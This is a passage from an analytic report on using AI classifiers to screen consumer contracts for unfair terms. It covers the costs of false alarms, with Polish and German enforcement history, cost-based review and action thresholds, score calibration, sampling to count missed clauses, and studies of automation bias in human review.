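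Heavily disguising a clause also has drawbacks for the business. Customers are less likely to be put off making a claim by a clause they don't understand, although staff could still explain it to anyone who complains. Obscure wording is a legal risk too, because the Directive requires plain, intelligible language and, in individual disputes, doubts about a term's meaning are resolved in the consumer's favour.

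Authorities want some kinds of rewording. If a business replaces "at any time" with thirty days' notice and a right to leave, the tool may stop flagging the clause because it has become fairer. A drop in flags therefore can't show whether contracts have improved or drafters have learned what the tool looks for. Someone would have to read the old and new versions to find out.

### Complaints and courts as a second route

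Defenders of screening could argue that a missed clause can still be challenged later, because consumers can complain, associations can sue and courts can refuse to enforce it. For example, according to *The Perfect Match* (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council complained to the country's consumer ombudsman about Tinder's terms, partly because consumers became bound by them just by using the service. The French association UFC-Que Choisir took Google, Facebook and Twitter to court.

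These are some of the best-known companies in the world, and people would read their contracts with or without a tool. Customers of a small gym or a regional energy supplier rely much more on their own complaints. An older SERNAC survey, reported by Mediabanco, found that one in two Chileans was not willing to complain. Going to court is harder still. An individual lawsuit usually costs far more than the consumer stands to gain, even though Chilean law gives consumers simpler procedures and local courts (Ministerio de Economía, 2024).

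The bigger weakness is that a clause which discourages claims also discourages complaints. In the car loan experiment, 57% of participants would have taken legal action when the contract didn't mention the fee, but only 10% when it did. If everyone believes a void clause, it may produce no complaints, and an authority could wrongly conclude that it does no harm. In 2018, when complaints and lawsuits were still almost the only check, Lippi and colleagues concluded that legal enforcement had failed to counter unfair terms effectively.

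Complaints are still valuable, because a customer may notice a surprising charge that no classifier would detect. But they provide a second check only if the authority assesses them independently of the tool. If officials ran every complaint through the software and closed those without a flag, they would miss the same clauses again.

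## What does a false alarm cost, and whom?

A false alarm does little harm if a case handler reads the clause and sees that it is fair. If nobody notices the mistake, the business may have to answer a letter, defend its reputation or fight a formal case, and consumers may lose a clause that was good for them.

| Stage | Who pays | Evidence on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A case handler dismisses the flag | The authority, in staff time | Error rates measured, reading time only assumed |
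| The business receives a letter or claim | The business, in legal costs or a lost clause | Some figures from Polish lawsuits |
| Somebody accuses the business publicly | The business, in lost customers | Argued, not measured |
| The authority opens a case or imposes a fine | The business and the authority | Maximum fine known, cost of mistaken cases not measured |

### A flag that a case handler dismisses

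The BERT classifier from the accuracy tests raises about 18 false alarms in an average contract. If a case handler needed five minutes to dismiss each one, the false alarms from 1,000 contracts would take 1,500 hours, most of a full-time employee's year. With GPT-4o, which flagged 26% of fair clauses, they would take about 3,600 hours.

Whether false alarms take extra time from the authority depends on what the case handler would have done without the screening tool. A lawyer who was going to read the whole contract would have read the wrongly flagged clauses anyway. If nobody was going to read it, checking those clauses takes hours away from other work, such as answering complaints.

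Authorities already struggle to handle the warnings they receive. Under the EU's Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, which governs joint work on cross-border cases, consumer groups and some other bodies can send alerts about suspected breaches. Citing a 2024 European Commission report, the retail and wholesale association EuroCommerce says in *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026) that a high volume of alerts increasingly overwhelms the authorities, and that many alerts lack the information needed to act on them. *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation for better enforcement* (2026), a joint statement by BEUC and the network of European Consumer Centres (ECC-Net), complains that several alerts have been pending for years. If a watchdog group forwarded every flag from a screening tool, the false alarms would delay valid alerts even further.

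### A letter to the business

UOKiK's soft calls carry no fine, but a business that receives one has to work out whether the office is right. A bank can ask its own lawyers, but a small online shop has to pay for advice. That advice may cost more than the clause is worth, so the owner may well delete the clause without arguing.

Oponowicz (2014), in *Niedozwolone postanowienia wzorców umów zawieranych z konsumentami*, describes how small Polish businesses reacted to lawsuits over unfair clauses. Many had copied a contract template from the internet without knowing that some of its clauses were unfair, and they often admitted the mistake and removed the clause at once. That is a good result if the clause is unfair. But an owner who can't judge the clause will probably react the same way to a false alarm, and the authority may then count the deletion as a success.

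### The Polish mass claims

Before Poland's 2016 reform, suspect clauses were easy to find and profitable to challenge. Consumers and consumer associations could ask a court to prohibit a clause in a standard contract, and the loser normally paid the winner's costs. Associations searched the terms of online shops and other businesses for wording that matched the register of prohibited clauses, then sued or offered to drop the matter for a payment.

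| Year | Suits filed | Suits resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,909 | 1,332 |
| 2011 | 5,976 | 3,728 |
| 2012 | 13,954 | 4,858 |
| 2013 | 41,016 | 12,627 |

Over these four years the court received about 42,000 more suits than it resolved. Oponowicz, who took the figures from the court, doubts that businesses were using more unfair terms. She thinks many claimants mainly wanted money, because some businesses faced dozens of suits over the same clause from different claimants with the same lawyer.

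Court files support her suspicion. Trzaskowski and Wild (2012), in *Kontrola abstrakcyjna wzorców umów w świetle badań sądowych*, examined 202 cases that led to register entries in 2010. One association, Towarzystwo Lexus, had brought 175 of them, and consumers only 13. In one file, the business produced an email offering to withdraw every suit for 360 zloty each, to cover the association's lawyer, if the business promised to stop using the clauses. In other cases, a draft settlement with a travel agency required the association to tell nobody that the agency had used unfair terms. The agency's customers would not have learned that they might have claims.

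Most of these suits were probably not false alarms. Trzaskowski and Wild report that the court dismissed only 96 claims in 2009 and 2010 together, which is at most about 7% of those it resolved, since it resolved 1,332 in 2010 alone. However, many businesses did not contest the claim, and those that paid to settle before a suit never got a judgment, so the true share of mistaken claims could be much higher.

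Matching the register's wording can easily produce a false alarm. Oponowicz gives the example of a business that uses one template for both consumers and companies. One clause sends all disputes to the court where the business is based, and the next exempts consumers. A search for prohibited wording would flag the first clause, even though it doesn't apply to consumers.

The claims were hardest on small businesses because the cost of a suit did not depend on the size of the defendant. The largest item was publishing the judgment in an official gazette, which cost the loser between 800 and 2,000 zloty, according to KIRP's *Opina z dnia 29 lipca 2014 r. do projektu zmian kpc* (2014), an opinion from the professional body of Poland's legal advisers. With 360 zloty for the other side's lawyer, a lost suit came to between 1,160 and 2,360 zloty, plus the court fee. Associations often filed a separate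 suit for each clause, so a shop that lost 20 suits over one copied template would have owed between 23,200 and 47,200 zloty, not counting court fees, its own lawyer or the owner's time.

The claims may also have done some good. Oponowicz thinks businesses had probably never looked so carefully at their consumer terms, though she has no figures to show it.

### How the claims ended

Most of the decline came before the reform. In December 2012 the Court of Appeal in Warsaw began to reject suits over clauses that were already on the register, even if the entry came from a case against another business. Other judges gradually followed. New suits fell to 3,109 in 2014 and to 35 in the first two months of 2015, according to Strzelecki's *Orzecznictwo sądów powszechnych w sprawach kontroli abstrakcyjnej postanowień wzorców umownych* (2015).

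Strzelecki believes the judges changed their approach because of the large number of suits. He sympathises with them but considers the new approach legally wrong. He also reports that an earlier cut in the lawyers' fee made the problem worse, perhaps because the associations filed more suits to earn the same amount.

The reform then removed the incentive. The Sejm's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o ochronie konkurencji i konsumentów* (2015), a law passed that August, brought unfair terms in standard contracts under the statute that UOKiK enforces. Associations, like consumers, can now only notify UOKiK of a clause, and nobody earns a lawyer's fee for a notification.

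Critics thought the government's draft law went too far. Bagdziński (2015), in *Projekt zmian w ustawie o ochronie konkurencji i konsumentów*, agreed that an "industry" of collecting court costs had developed, but objected that the draft replaced the lawsuits with much harsher administrative proceedings and took away consumers' right to start an abstract review in court. The court files show that consumers had rarely used that right.

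The loss of the associations may matter more. The court resolved 12,627 suits in 2013, while UOKiK issued three decisions in 2025. Many of the suits were duplicates, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. Still, Poland ended the abusive claims partly by leaving only one office to bring cases.

### German warning letters

Germany lets associations and competitors challenge unfair terms but limits how they can profit from doing so. They usually begin by sending the business a warning letter, called an *Abmahnung*, asking it to stop using a clause and to promise to pay a penalty if it uses the clause again. If the letter is justified, the business normally has to reimburse the sender's necessary costs. If a business signs such a promise over a lawful clause, it can't use that clause again without incurring the penalty.

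Germany tightened its Act against Unfair Competition in December 2020. Someone who sends a warning letter has no valid claim if the main purpose is to collect costs or penalties. A competitor that sends far more letters than its own business could justify risks having its claims rejected as abusive. For minor breaches by businesses with fewer than 100 employees, the law caps the penalty at €1,000. Consumer associations must be on an official list, which excludes those likely to pursue claims mainly for income.

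The most useful rule for automated screening is that the recipient of an unjustified letter can recover its own legal costs, up to the amount the sender demanded. This makes the sender pay for a false alarm, which would give one that relied on software a reason to check each flag first. However, the rule only helps a business that realises the letter is wrong and is prepared to say so, and a small shop owner who signs straight away gets nothing back.

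Competitors can no longer recover their costs for letters about missing information on a website, which software can find very easily. This further limit may help less than it seems to, because it does not generally cover unfair terms.

### A public accusation

When a newspaper or watchdog group publishes a false alarm, customers may cancel or buy elsewhere, and a later correction won't reach all of them. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much business companies lose this way.

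In the draft settlement with the travel agency, the association promised to end the dispute and to stay silent, presumably because it expected the agency to value both. But the association may also have wanted to hide its own conduct, since the draft required both sides to keep the settlement secret.

Publishing flags that no one has checked would be especially unfair. Nearly every business would appear on a list of those with flagged clauses, so readers could not tell from it which had done something wrong. A well-known platform would probably suffer little harm. A new shop has more to lose, because the list may be one of the first things people find when they search for its name.

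### A formal case or fine

A false alarm that leads to a formal case harms both the business and the authority. The business risks a heavy fine and, if it appeals, may have to pay lawyers for years. The authority uses up one of the few cases it can bring. A single mistaken case would have made up about 6% of the proceedings on unfair terms that UOKiK opened in 2025. If the authority then lost in court, other businesses might be more willing to fight.

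Even a business that wins does not get a ruling that its clause is fair. Woźna-Burdziak explains that UOKiK's president can only discontinue the proceedings, and that a consumer may still challenge the same clause in court.

The business can also end the case early by promising to change the clause. If UOKiK accepts, it makes the promise binding, can require progress reports and does not rule that the clause is unfair. This deal is sensible when the clause is unfair, but a business with a lawful clause may also accept it because it costs less than a defence, and then nobody discovers the false alarm.

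Bagdziński was also concerned that the draft reform extended the period in which UOKiK could act from six months to three years, so a business could be fined over a clause it had stopped using two years earlier. Such a long period makes old copies of contracts more useful to an authority, but it also means a mistaken flag on an old copy can still cause trouble.

### Lawful clauses and ignored warnings

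A false alarm harms consumers when it leads a business to drop a clause that helped them. For instance, Galassi and colleagues' classifiers sometimes mistakenly flagged clauses that let customers end the contract, and a nervous shop owner might delete such a clause.

Other lawful clauses restrict some customers to protect the rest. For example, a marketplace may reserve the right to suspend an account without notice if it suspects fraud. If a false alarm led the marketplace to drop this clause and it had to warn every suspect before suspending them, more buyers would lose money.

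Outdated findings can also cause businesses to lose lawful clauses. Bagdziński writes that some entries in the register date from a time when Polish consumers were considered less well informed than other Europeans. He adds that UOKiK used to challenge businesses, such as estate agents, for stating their price as a formula, a practice that EU law and then Polish law later allowed. A tool trained on the older findings would flag lawful price clauses.

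Nobody seems to have counted the lawful clauses that businesses have dropped in response to a flag. An authority could start by having a lawyer review a sample of the clauses that businesses removed after its soft calls.

False alarms may also teach consumers to ignore warnings. If a browser add-on displayed BERT's flags, people would see about 37 warnings in an average contract, roughly half of them wrong. Most people would probably stop reading the warnings after a few contracts and miss any that mattered. Nobody seems to have tested how people react to such warnings over time.

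### What retailers and consumer groups want

In June 2026 EuroCommerce, a retailers' association, asked the European Commission to develop more digital tools for national authorities, including algorithms that detect misleading practices and check whether businesses keep their promises. It wants authorities to start with softer measures and use fines and restrictions on market access only as a last resort. It also asked for clear procedural safeguards for businesses under investigation.

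EuroCommerce mainly has in mind online marketplaces and sellers from outside the EU, which compete with its members. It might be less enthusiastic about a tool that flagged clauses in its own members' contracts. Its preference for softer measures would still reduce the harm from false alarms, because a letter sent by mistake does much less damage than a fine.

In November 2026 EuroCommerce and two other retail associations responded to the Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, a new EU law on consumer protection online. In their statement, published as EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they call for effective enforcement but say the proposal would burden "trustworthy retailers" with disproportionate costs. They object to the proposal's new duties, not to screening, and give no figure for the costs.

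Consumer groups worry more about too little enforcement than too much. BEUC and ECC-Net argue that the longer a case takes, the longer consumers remain exposed to harmful practices. They do not discuss false alarms or estimate how much harm the delays cause.

The consumer groups have the better argument if a case handler checks every flag, because dismissing a false alarm takes minutes, while an unfair clause can cost customers money for years. Their argument is much weaker when a small business receives an unchecked flag, because the business may have to pay for a lawyer or give up a lawful clause.

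## Where should the threshold be set, and how can misses be counted?

An authority needs a low threshold for sending a clause to a case handler and a much higher one for acting against a business, because reading a clause takes minutes while a mistaken case can cost a business thousands of euros. The authority can calculate both thresholds from the consequences of each kind of mistake, but only if the tool's scores are accurate probabilities, and often they are not. To find out how many unfair clauses the tool misses, someone has to read a random sample of the clauses it did not flag.

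### When a clause is worth reading

Suppose that reviewing a clause costs €10 in staff time and that catching an unfair one is worth €200 to consumers. (All the costs in this section are invented.) If the clause has a probability p of being unfair, a review is worth p × €200 on average. The authority pays the €10 either way, so it should review the clause if

p > cost of review / value of catching an unfair clause = 10 / 200 = 5%

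Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derive the same rule for payment fraud in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*. The bank pays a fixed cost to investigate a transfer and loses the whole amount if it lets a fraudulent one through. If an investigation costs €10, a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud is well worth investigating, because ignoring it would cost €100 on average.

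Their threshold falls as the amount at stake rises, and an authority could do the same with its own. If catching a clause in a large bank's contract were worth €20,000, the threshold would be 0.05%, so a case handler should read nearly the whole contract. If catching one in a small gym's contract were worth €20, the threshold would be 50%.

The value should also reflect what happens after the review. If only half of the unfair clauses that case handlers identify are changed, catching one is worth €100 on average and the threshold rises to 10%.

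### When to act against a business

Now suppose that acting against a fair clause costs €20,000, mostly to the business, and that failing to act against an unfair one costs consumers €5,000. Acting then costs (1 − p) × €20,000 on average, and not acting costs p × €5,000. Acting is cheaper if

p > C(wrong action) / [C(wrong action) + C(failure to act)] = 20,000 / 25,000 = 80%

This is a standard result for classifiers. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example, in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Legal theorists have applied the formula to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 90%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%.

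The authority needs separate thresholds for reading a clause and for acting against it. A clause with a 50% chance of being unfair is worth reading, since the review costs €10 and is worth €100 on average. But acting against it would cost €10,000 on average, compared with €2,500 for leaving it alone. If the authority used a single threshold of 5%, it would act against many businesses that had probably done nothing wrong. At 80%, it would never read most of the doubtful clauses, where a lawyer's judgment is most useful.

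The 80% threshold should also apply to the probability after a case handler has read the clause in context, not to the tool's score, because the rest of the contract can make a clause look better or worse. Even with a 95% probability that a clause is unfair, acting without reading it would cost an average of €1,000 in wrong actions, a hundred times the price of a review.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises conventional methods for making a tool decide every case, even when it is uncertain. With the costs above, the tool should decide alone only when a clause scores below 5%, and a person should review the rest.

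Milder actions have lower thresholds. If sending a soft call by mistake cost a business €500 and failing to send a justified one still cost consumers €5,000, the threshold would be about 9%.

### A programme of 200,000 clauses

Suppose that an authority screens 200,000 clauses, or a little over 1,000 average contracts. If 10.9% of them are unfair and the tool makes errors at the rates estimated earlier for BERT (89.2% recall and a 10.8% false alarm rate), the results are:

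| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses | 19,446 | 2,354 | 21,800 |
| Fair clauses | 19,246 | 158,954 | 178,200 |
| Total | 38,692 | 161,308 | 200,000 |

Reading all the flags would cost about €387,000 and catch unfair clauses worth €3.9 million. If staff have time to read only 10,000 flags and pick them at random, they find about 5,000 unfair clauses, or 23% of the total. If the tool ranks the flags so well that the top 10,000 are all unfair, they find 46%. In both cases, the tool's recall of 89% is a poor measure of how many unfair clauses the authority finds, because the unread flags contain four to six times as many unfair clauses as the tool missed.

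Lowering the threshold would not help this authority, because its staff cannot read every clause that is already flagged. If they read the highest-scoring clauses first, they would never reach the extra flags. If they read in random order, they would find fewer unfair clauses, because the extra flags are more often false alarms. Better ranking would help more, especially if the authority multiplied each clause's probability of being unfair by its value. A clause with a 30% chance of being unfair in a contract with a million customers would then come before one with a 90% chance in a contract with a thousand.

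The authority would gain even more from additional staff. An average flag costs €10 to read and is worth about €100, so with these figures the authority should pay for the extra reading if it can.

### Does a score of 0.8 mean 80%?

Both thresholds are probabilities, so the authority needs to know whether the tool's scores can be read as probabilities too. A tool is calibrated if about 80% of the clauses it scores at 0.8 are unfair, and likewise for every other score. A tool can score every unfair clause above every fair one and still be badly calibrated.

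To check this, the authority can group clauses with similar scores, have lawyers judge them without seeing the scores, and compare the share judged unfair in each group with the group's average score. Meteorologists have used the same method to check rain forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table of 123 forecasts, in which it rained after eight of the 15 that gave a chance of 40% to 49%. That is 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low, though 15 is a small sample. Groups that cover a wide range of scores can hide errors, but narrowing the range can leave too few clauses in each group for a reliable comparison.

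For a tool like BERT, a score of 0.8 probably means much less than 80%. Juttu and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses, so it learned to expect that half of all clauses are unfair. If its scores were accurate for that mix, they can be converted to real contracts by using odds, which are p / (1 − p):

true odds = odds from the score × (share unfair / share fair)

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. With 10.9% of clauses unfair, the true odds are 4 × 0.109 / 0.891 = 0.49, or a probability of 33%.

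| Score after training on half unfair clauses | Probability if 10.9% are unfair |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.97 | 80% |

If an authority mistook a score of 0.8 for the 80% threshold and acted on every clause above it, it could be wrong about two-thirds of the clauses scoring just above 0.8. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is also too high for deciding which clauses to review, because the 5% review threshold corresponds to a score of 0.30.

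Juttu and colleagues preferred BERT to a similar model partly for its "stable calibration", but the results they report are accuracy, precision, recall and F1, none of which measures calibration. They give scores of 0.01 to 0.96 for their 937 website passages, but don't make clear whether these are scores for unfairness. If they are, even the highest score would mean only about a 75% chance that the passage is unfair at this base rate.

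Other tools, such as CLAUDETTE's support vector machines, produce a total that can be any number, not a probability. A common remedy, called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to clauses whose labels are known:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(s − m)))

Here s is the total, m is the total that gives a probability of 50%, and w sets how steeply the curve rises. If m is 1 and w is 2, a total of 0.5 gives a probability of 27%. But Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this curve suits tools whose scores are too cautious and may make an overconfident tool worse. The authority should therefore check the result on fresh clauses.

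Once a tool is calibrated across all thresholds, the authority can move the threshold when its costs change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, points out that a tool can also be calibrated at just one threshold. That takes less work, but the scores may be very unreliable elsewhere, so the authority would have to recalibrate the tool if it changed the threshold.

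Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that when a model classifies text with over 90% confidence, it may be correct substantially less than 90% of the time.

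Models also differ a great deal in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 models how confident they were in their answers and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 (lower is better), while random guessing with suitably low confidence would have scored 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model that Badhe and Tiwari used to judge unfair clauses, scored 0.367. The questions were not about contracts, but an authority shouldn't apply an 80% threshold to this model's stated confidence without checking it first.

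### Counting the misses

Calibration checks can show what a score means, but the authority also needs to know how many unfair clauses are among those that nobody reads. Lawyers in American lawsuits have the same problem when software helps them select the relevant documents they must hand over to the other side, often from a collection of millions. They read a random sample of the documents that were not selected to estimate what share of them are relevant, which they call the elusion rate.

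In the programme above, the elusion rate is 2,354 / 161,308, or about 1.5%. The authority would not know this figure, but it could estimate it by having a lawyer read 300 random unflagged clauses. If none were unfair, the authority could be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no unfair clauses in n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 1% and n is 300. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends approximating the upper limit as 3 / n, which it calls the "Rule of Three".

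A limit of 1% would mean at most about 1,600 missed clauses, and so a recall of at least 92%. But this tool really misses more than that, and a sample of 300 would come up empty only about once in 80 tries. Usually the lawyer would find around four unfair clauses, and the estimate would be very rough:

| Unflagged clauses read | Unfair clauses found (typical) | Estimated misses (95% range) | Recall | Cost at €10 each |
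|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 600 to 5,500 | 78% to 97% | €3,000 |
| 2,400 | 35 | 1,600 to 3,300 | 86% to 92% | €24,000 |

The larger sample is close to a traditional size in American document review. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that lawyers quote such margins when they could simply say they read a random sample of 2,400. The margin can also mislead, because two points either way would be very imprecise if the true rate were 1.5%. (At such a low rate, the actual margin is only about half a point.)

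A low elusion rate does not prove high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software selects 100,000 documents, but only 55,000 of them are relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents make up 5% of those set aside, so the elusion rate is 5% even though recall is only 55%. In the German collection of consumer contracts, a tool that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 4.8% and a recall of zero.

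### Unfair clauses that a case handler dismissed

A sample of unflagged clauses can't reveal unfair clauses that the tool flagged and a case handler wrongly dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much such mistakes can lower recall, using a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody has read the rest. A sample of the unread documents suggests a recall of 76%. Samples of the reviewed documents then show that 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant and 10% of those marked relevant were not, which lowers the estimated recall to 37%.

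Those error rates are extreme, but something similar has happened in practice. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. In one, 24 people worked with software that learned from their decisions. A sample of the documents the software set aside contained nothing relevant, so the standard check put recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection and found 73 relevant ones, of which the review had caught only 64%. With so few relevant documents in the sample, true recall could be anywhere from about 53% to 75%.

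An authority can avoid this problem by sampling from all clauses, whether or not the tool flagged them. In the programme above, a sample of 2,400 would contain about 260 unfair clauses, enough to estimate recall to within about four percentage points. That is nearly as precise as reading 2,400 unflagged clauses, and it also covers the case handlers' mistakes.

The people who review the sample make mistakes too. When Redgrave's researchers showed their expert an AI tool's reasons for disagreeing with him, he changed ten of his decisions from irrelevant to relevant. If those changes were right, he had originally missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that sells review software, recommend that reviewers first judge the sample without knowing what the software decided. They can then recheck the disagreements and log every change.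 An authority could hide the software's decisions from its reviewers by mixing flagged and unflagged clauses.

Even a good sample provides little information about rare clauses. If a type of unfair clause occurs once in 5,000 clauses, a sample of 2,400 will probably contain none, even if that type does serious harm. An authority worried about such a type would have to search for it separately.

American courts have not settled how much checking is enough. ACEDS reports that courts in cases about Uber and insulin prices rejected plans to sample only the unread documents and required samples from all three piles. But in August 2026, another court required less. Berman (2026) explains in *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* that the parties had agreed to sample the documents marked as irrelevant. The court refused to order a sample of those marked as relevant, because the rules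 do not forbid handing over too much. It also refused to order a second check of documents excluded before the review, because the parties had already agreed to sample those.

An authority should be stricter about false alarms than that court was, because an extra document in a lawsuit does little harm, but a mistaken letter can cost a small business money. It also needs to check what it excluded at the start, such as web pages the crawler never fetched.

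In July 2026, another court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that the court wanted evidence of a specific deficiency, but the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents, some 204,444. This is difficult for outsiders, because the estimates they can't see may be the best evidence of a deficiency.

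### Objections to thresholds based on cost

Nobody knows the true costs. The earlier estimates of the yearly loss from a single missed clause, for instance, were €140,000 and €1.16 million. But the review threshold would stay fairly low, between about 1% and 20%, even if each of the two figures used to calculate it could be half or double the assumed value. With the same uncertainty, the action threshold could be anywhere between 50% and 94%. An authority can therefore rely on a rough calculation to decide what to read, but not to decide whom to act against.

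The costs also fall on different people. Adding them treats €5,000 lost by one shop owner as equal to €1 lost by each of 5,000 customers, which is a moral choice that the formula cannot justify. An authority that counts only its own costs will set the wrong threshold. If a mistaken case costs it €2,000 in staff time and it ignores the €18,000 that falls on others, the threshold drops from 80% to 29%.

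Ranking by value has a similar problem, because case handlers might never read the contracts that small businesses give their customers. The authority could reserve some reading time for these contracts, though a random sample of all clauses would include some clauses from them anyway.

The most serious objection is that the Directive's test for unfairness concerns good faith and imbalance, not cost. A fair clause does not become unfair because ignoring it would be expensive. The action threshold can help an authority decide whether a case is worth pursuing, but it should not affect whether the authority finds the clause unfair.

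A high probability may not be enough to justify a finding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bus injures a colour-blind woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. The company is 80% likely to be responsible, well above the 50% a civil case is usually taken to require. Yet most people think she should not win on that figure alone.

Nearly all the platform contracts in the CLAUDETTE collection contained a potentially unfair clause, so an authority could be more than 90% sure that the next one did too without reading it. Fining the company on that basis would be absurd. A flag is better evidence because it depends on the wording of a particular clause, but the score is still only an estimate of how often clauses with similar scores are unfair.

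Some philosophers consider this distrust of statistics a bias, since eyewitnesses are often less reliable. Others argue that a court should not find against someone when evidence it would reasonably expect to see is missing. An authority doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the missing evidence is usually the rest of the contract, and reading it is a small burden compared with a wrong action.

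## Do human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

Human review is only a partial safeguard, though authorities often defend screening software by saying that a person makes the final decision, as UOKiK's officials do with ARBUZ. Reviewers can reject many false alarms if they have enough time and can check the tool's reasons against the contract. But in experiments, people also accepted a lot of wrong advice when they would have done better without it. Reviewers who see only flagged clauses also can't catch the ones the tool missed.

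There seems to be no published experiment on people reviewing flags in consumer contracts, so the best evidence comes from courts, benefits advice and hospitals.

### What checking the flags can fix

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, this bias leads people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to point out. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

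A case handler who confirms a false alarm is acting on wrong advice. A lawyer who skims the unmarked parts of a contract may overlook an unfair clause that the tool missed.

Suppose that case handlers dismiss 80% of the BERT classifier's false alarms, but also wrongly dismiss 10% of the unfair clauses it flags. (Both figures are invented.) About half of BERT's flags are correct in ordinary contracts. Of every 200 flags, 90 unfair clauses and 20 fair ones would therefore remain, and precision would rise from 50% to 82%. Recall would fall from 89% to 80%, because

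recall after review = tool's recall × share of correct flags that reviewers confirm

That share can't be more than 100%, so checking flags can never raise recall.

### Experiments with officials, doctors and lawyers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food aid. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%.

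The suggestions helped on average, but wrong ones made caseworkers much less accurate. On the questions for which the chatbot sometimes gave a wrong answer, caseworkers got 38% right alone, 73% with a correct suggestion and only 19% with a wrong one. On the four easy questions in this group, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and there was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it really was.

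Experience helps reviewers catch a tool's mistakes, but they still miss some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right ones probably improved accuracy.

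*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to missed clauses. In this study, 259 clinicians were asked to treat patients with breathing failure. Wrong predictions from an AI system cut the accuracy of their decisions from 62% to 50%. For another group, the system withheld its wrong predictions and showed a message leaving the decision to the clinicians. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left more conditions untreated than clinicians did without the system, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether a condition was present. The effect on a lawyer could be larger, because the absence of a flag looks much more like a sign that a clause is fair.

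The most encouraging study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), examines court review of debt cases in Los Angeles that creditors can win because the debtor never responds. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, and the file averages 55 pages. Human review was unreliable even before AI was involved. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court granted every one, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

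The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone, while others used an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which recommended whether each legal requirement was met and linked to the relevant passages in the file. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

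The students may have done better than the caseworkers because they could check each recommendation against a quotation from the file. The caseworkers saw only the chatbot's answer, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five earlier studies that are consistent with this. Across their 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

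A case handler checking a flag can quickly see whether a contract promises thirty days' notice, but has to think much harder about whether a clause is contrary to good faith. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for choosing a figure. Case handlers will probably also be better at spotting a flag that misquotes a clause than one that misapplies the law.

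### Green's case against relying on human oversight

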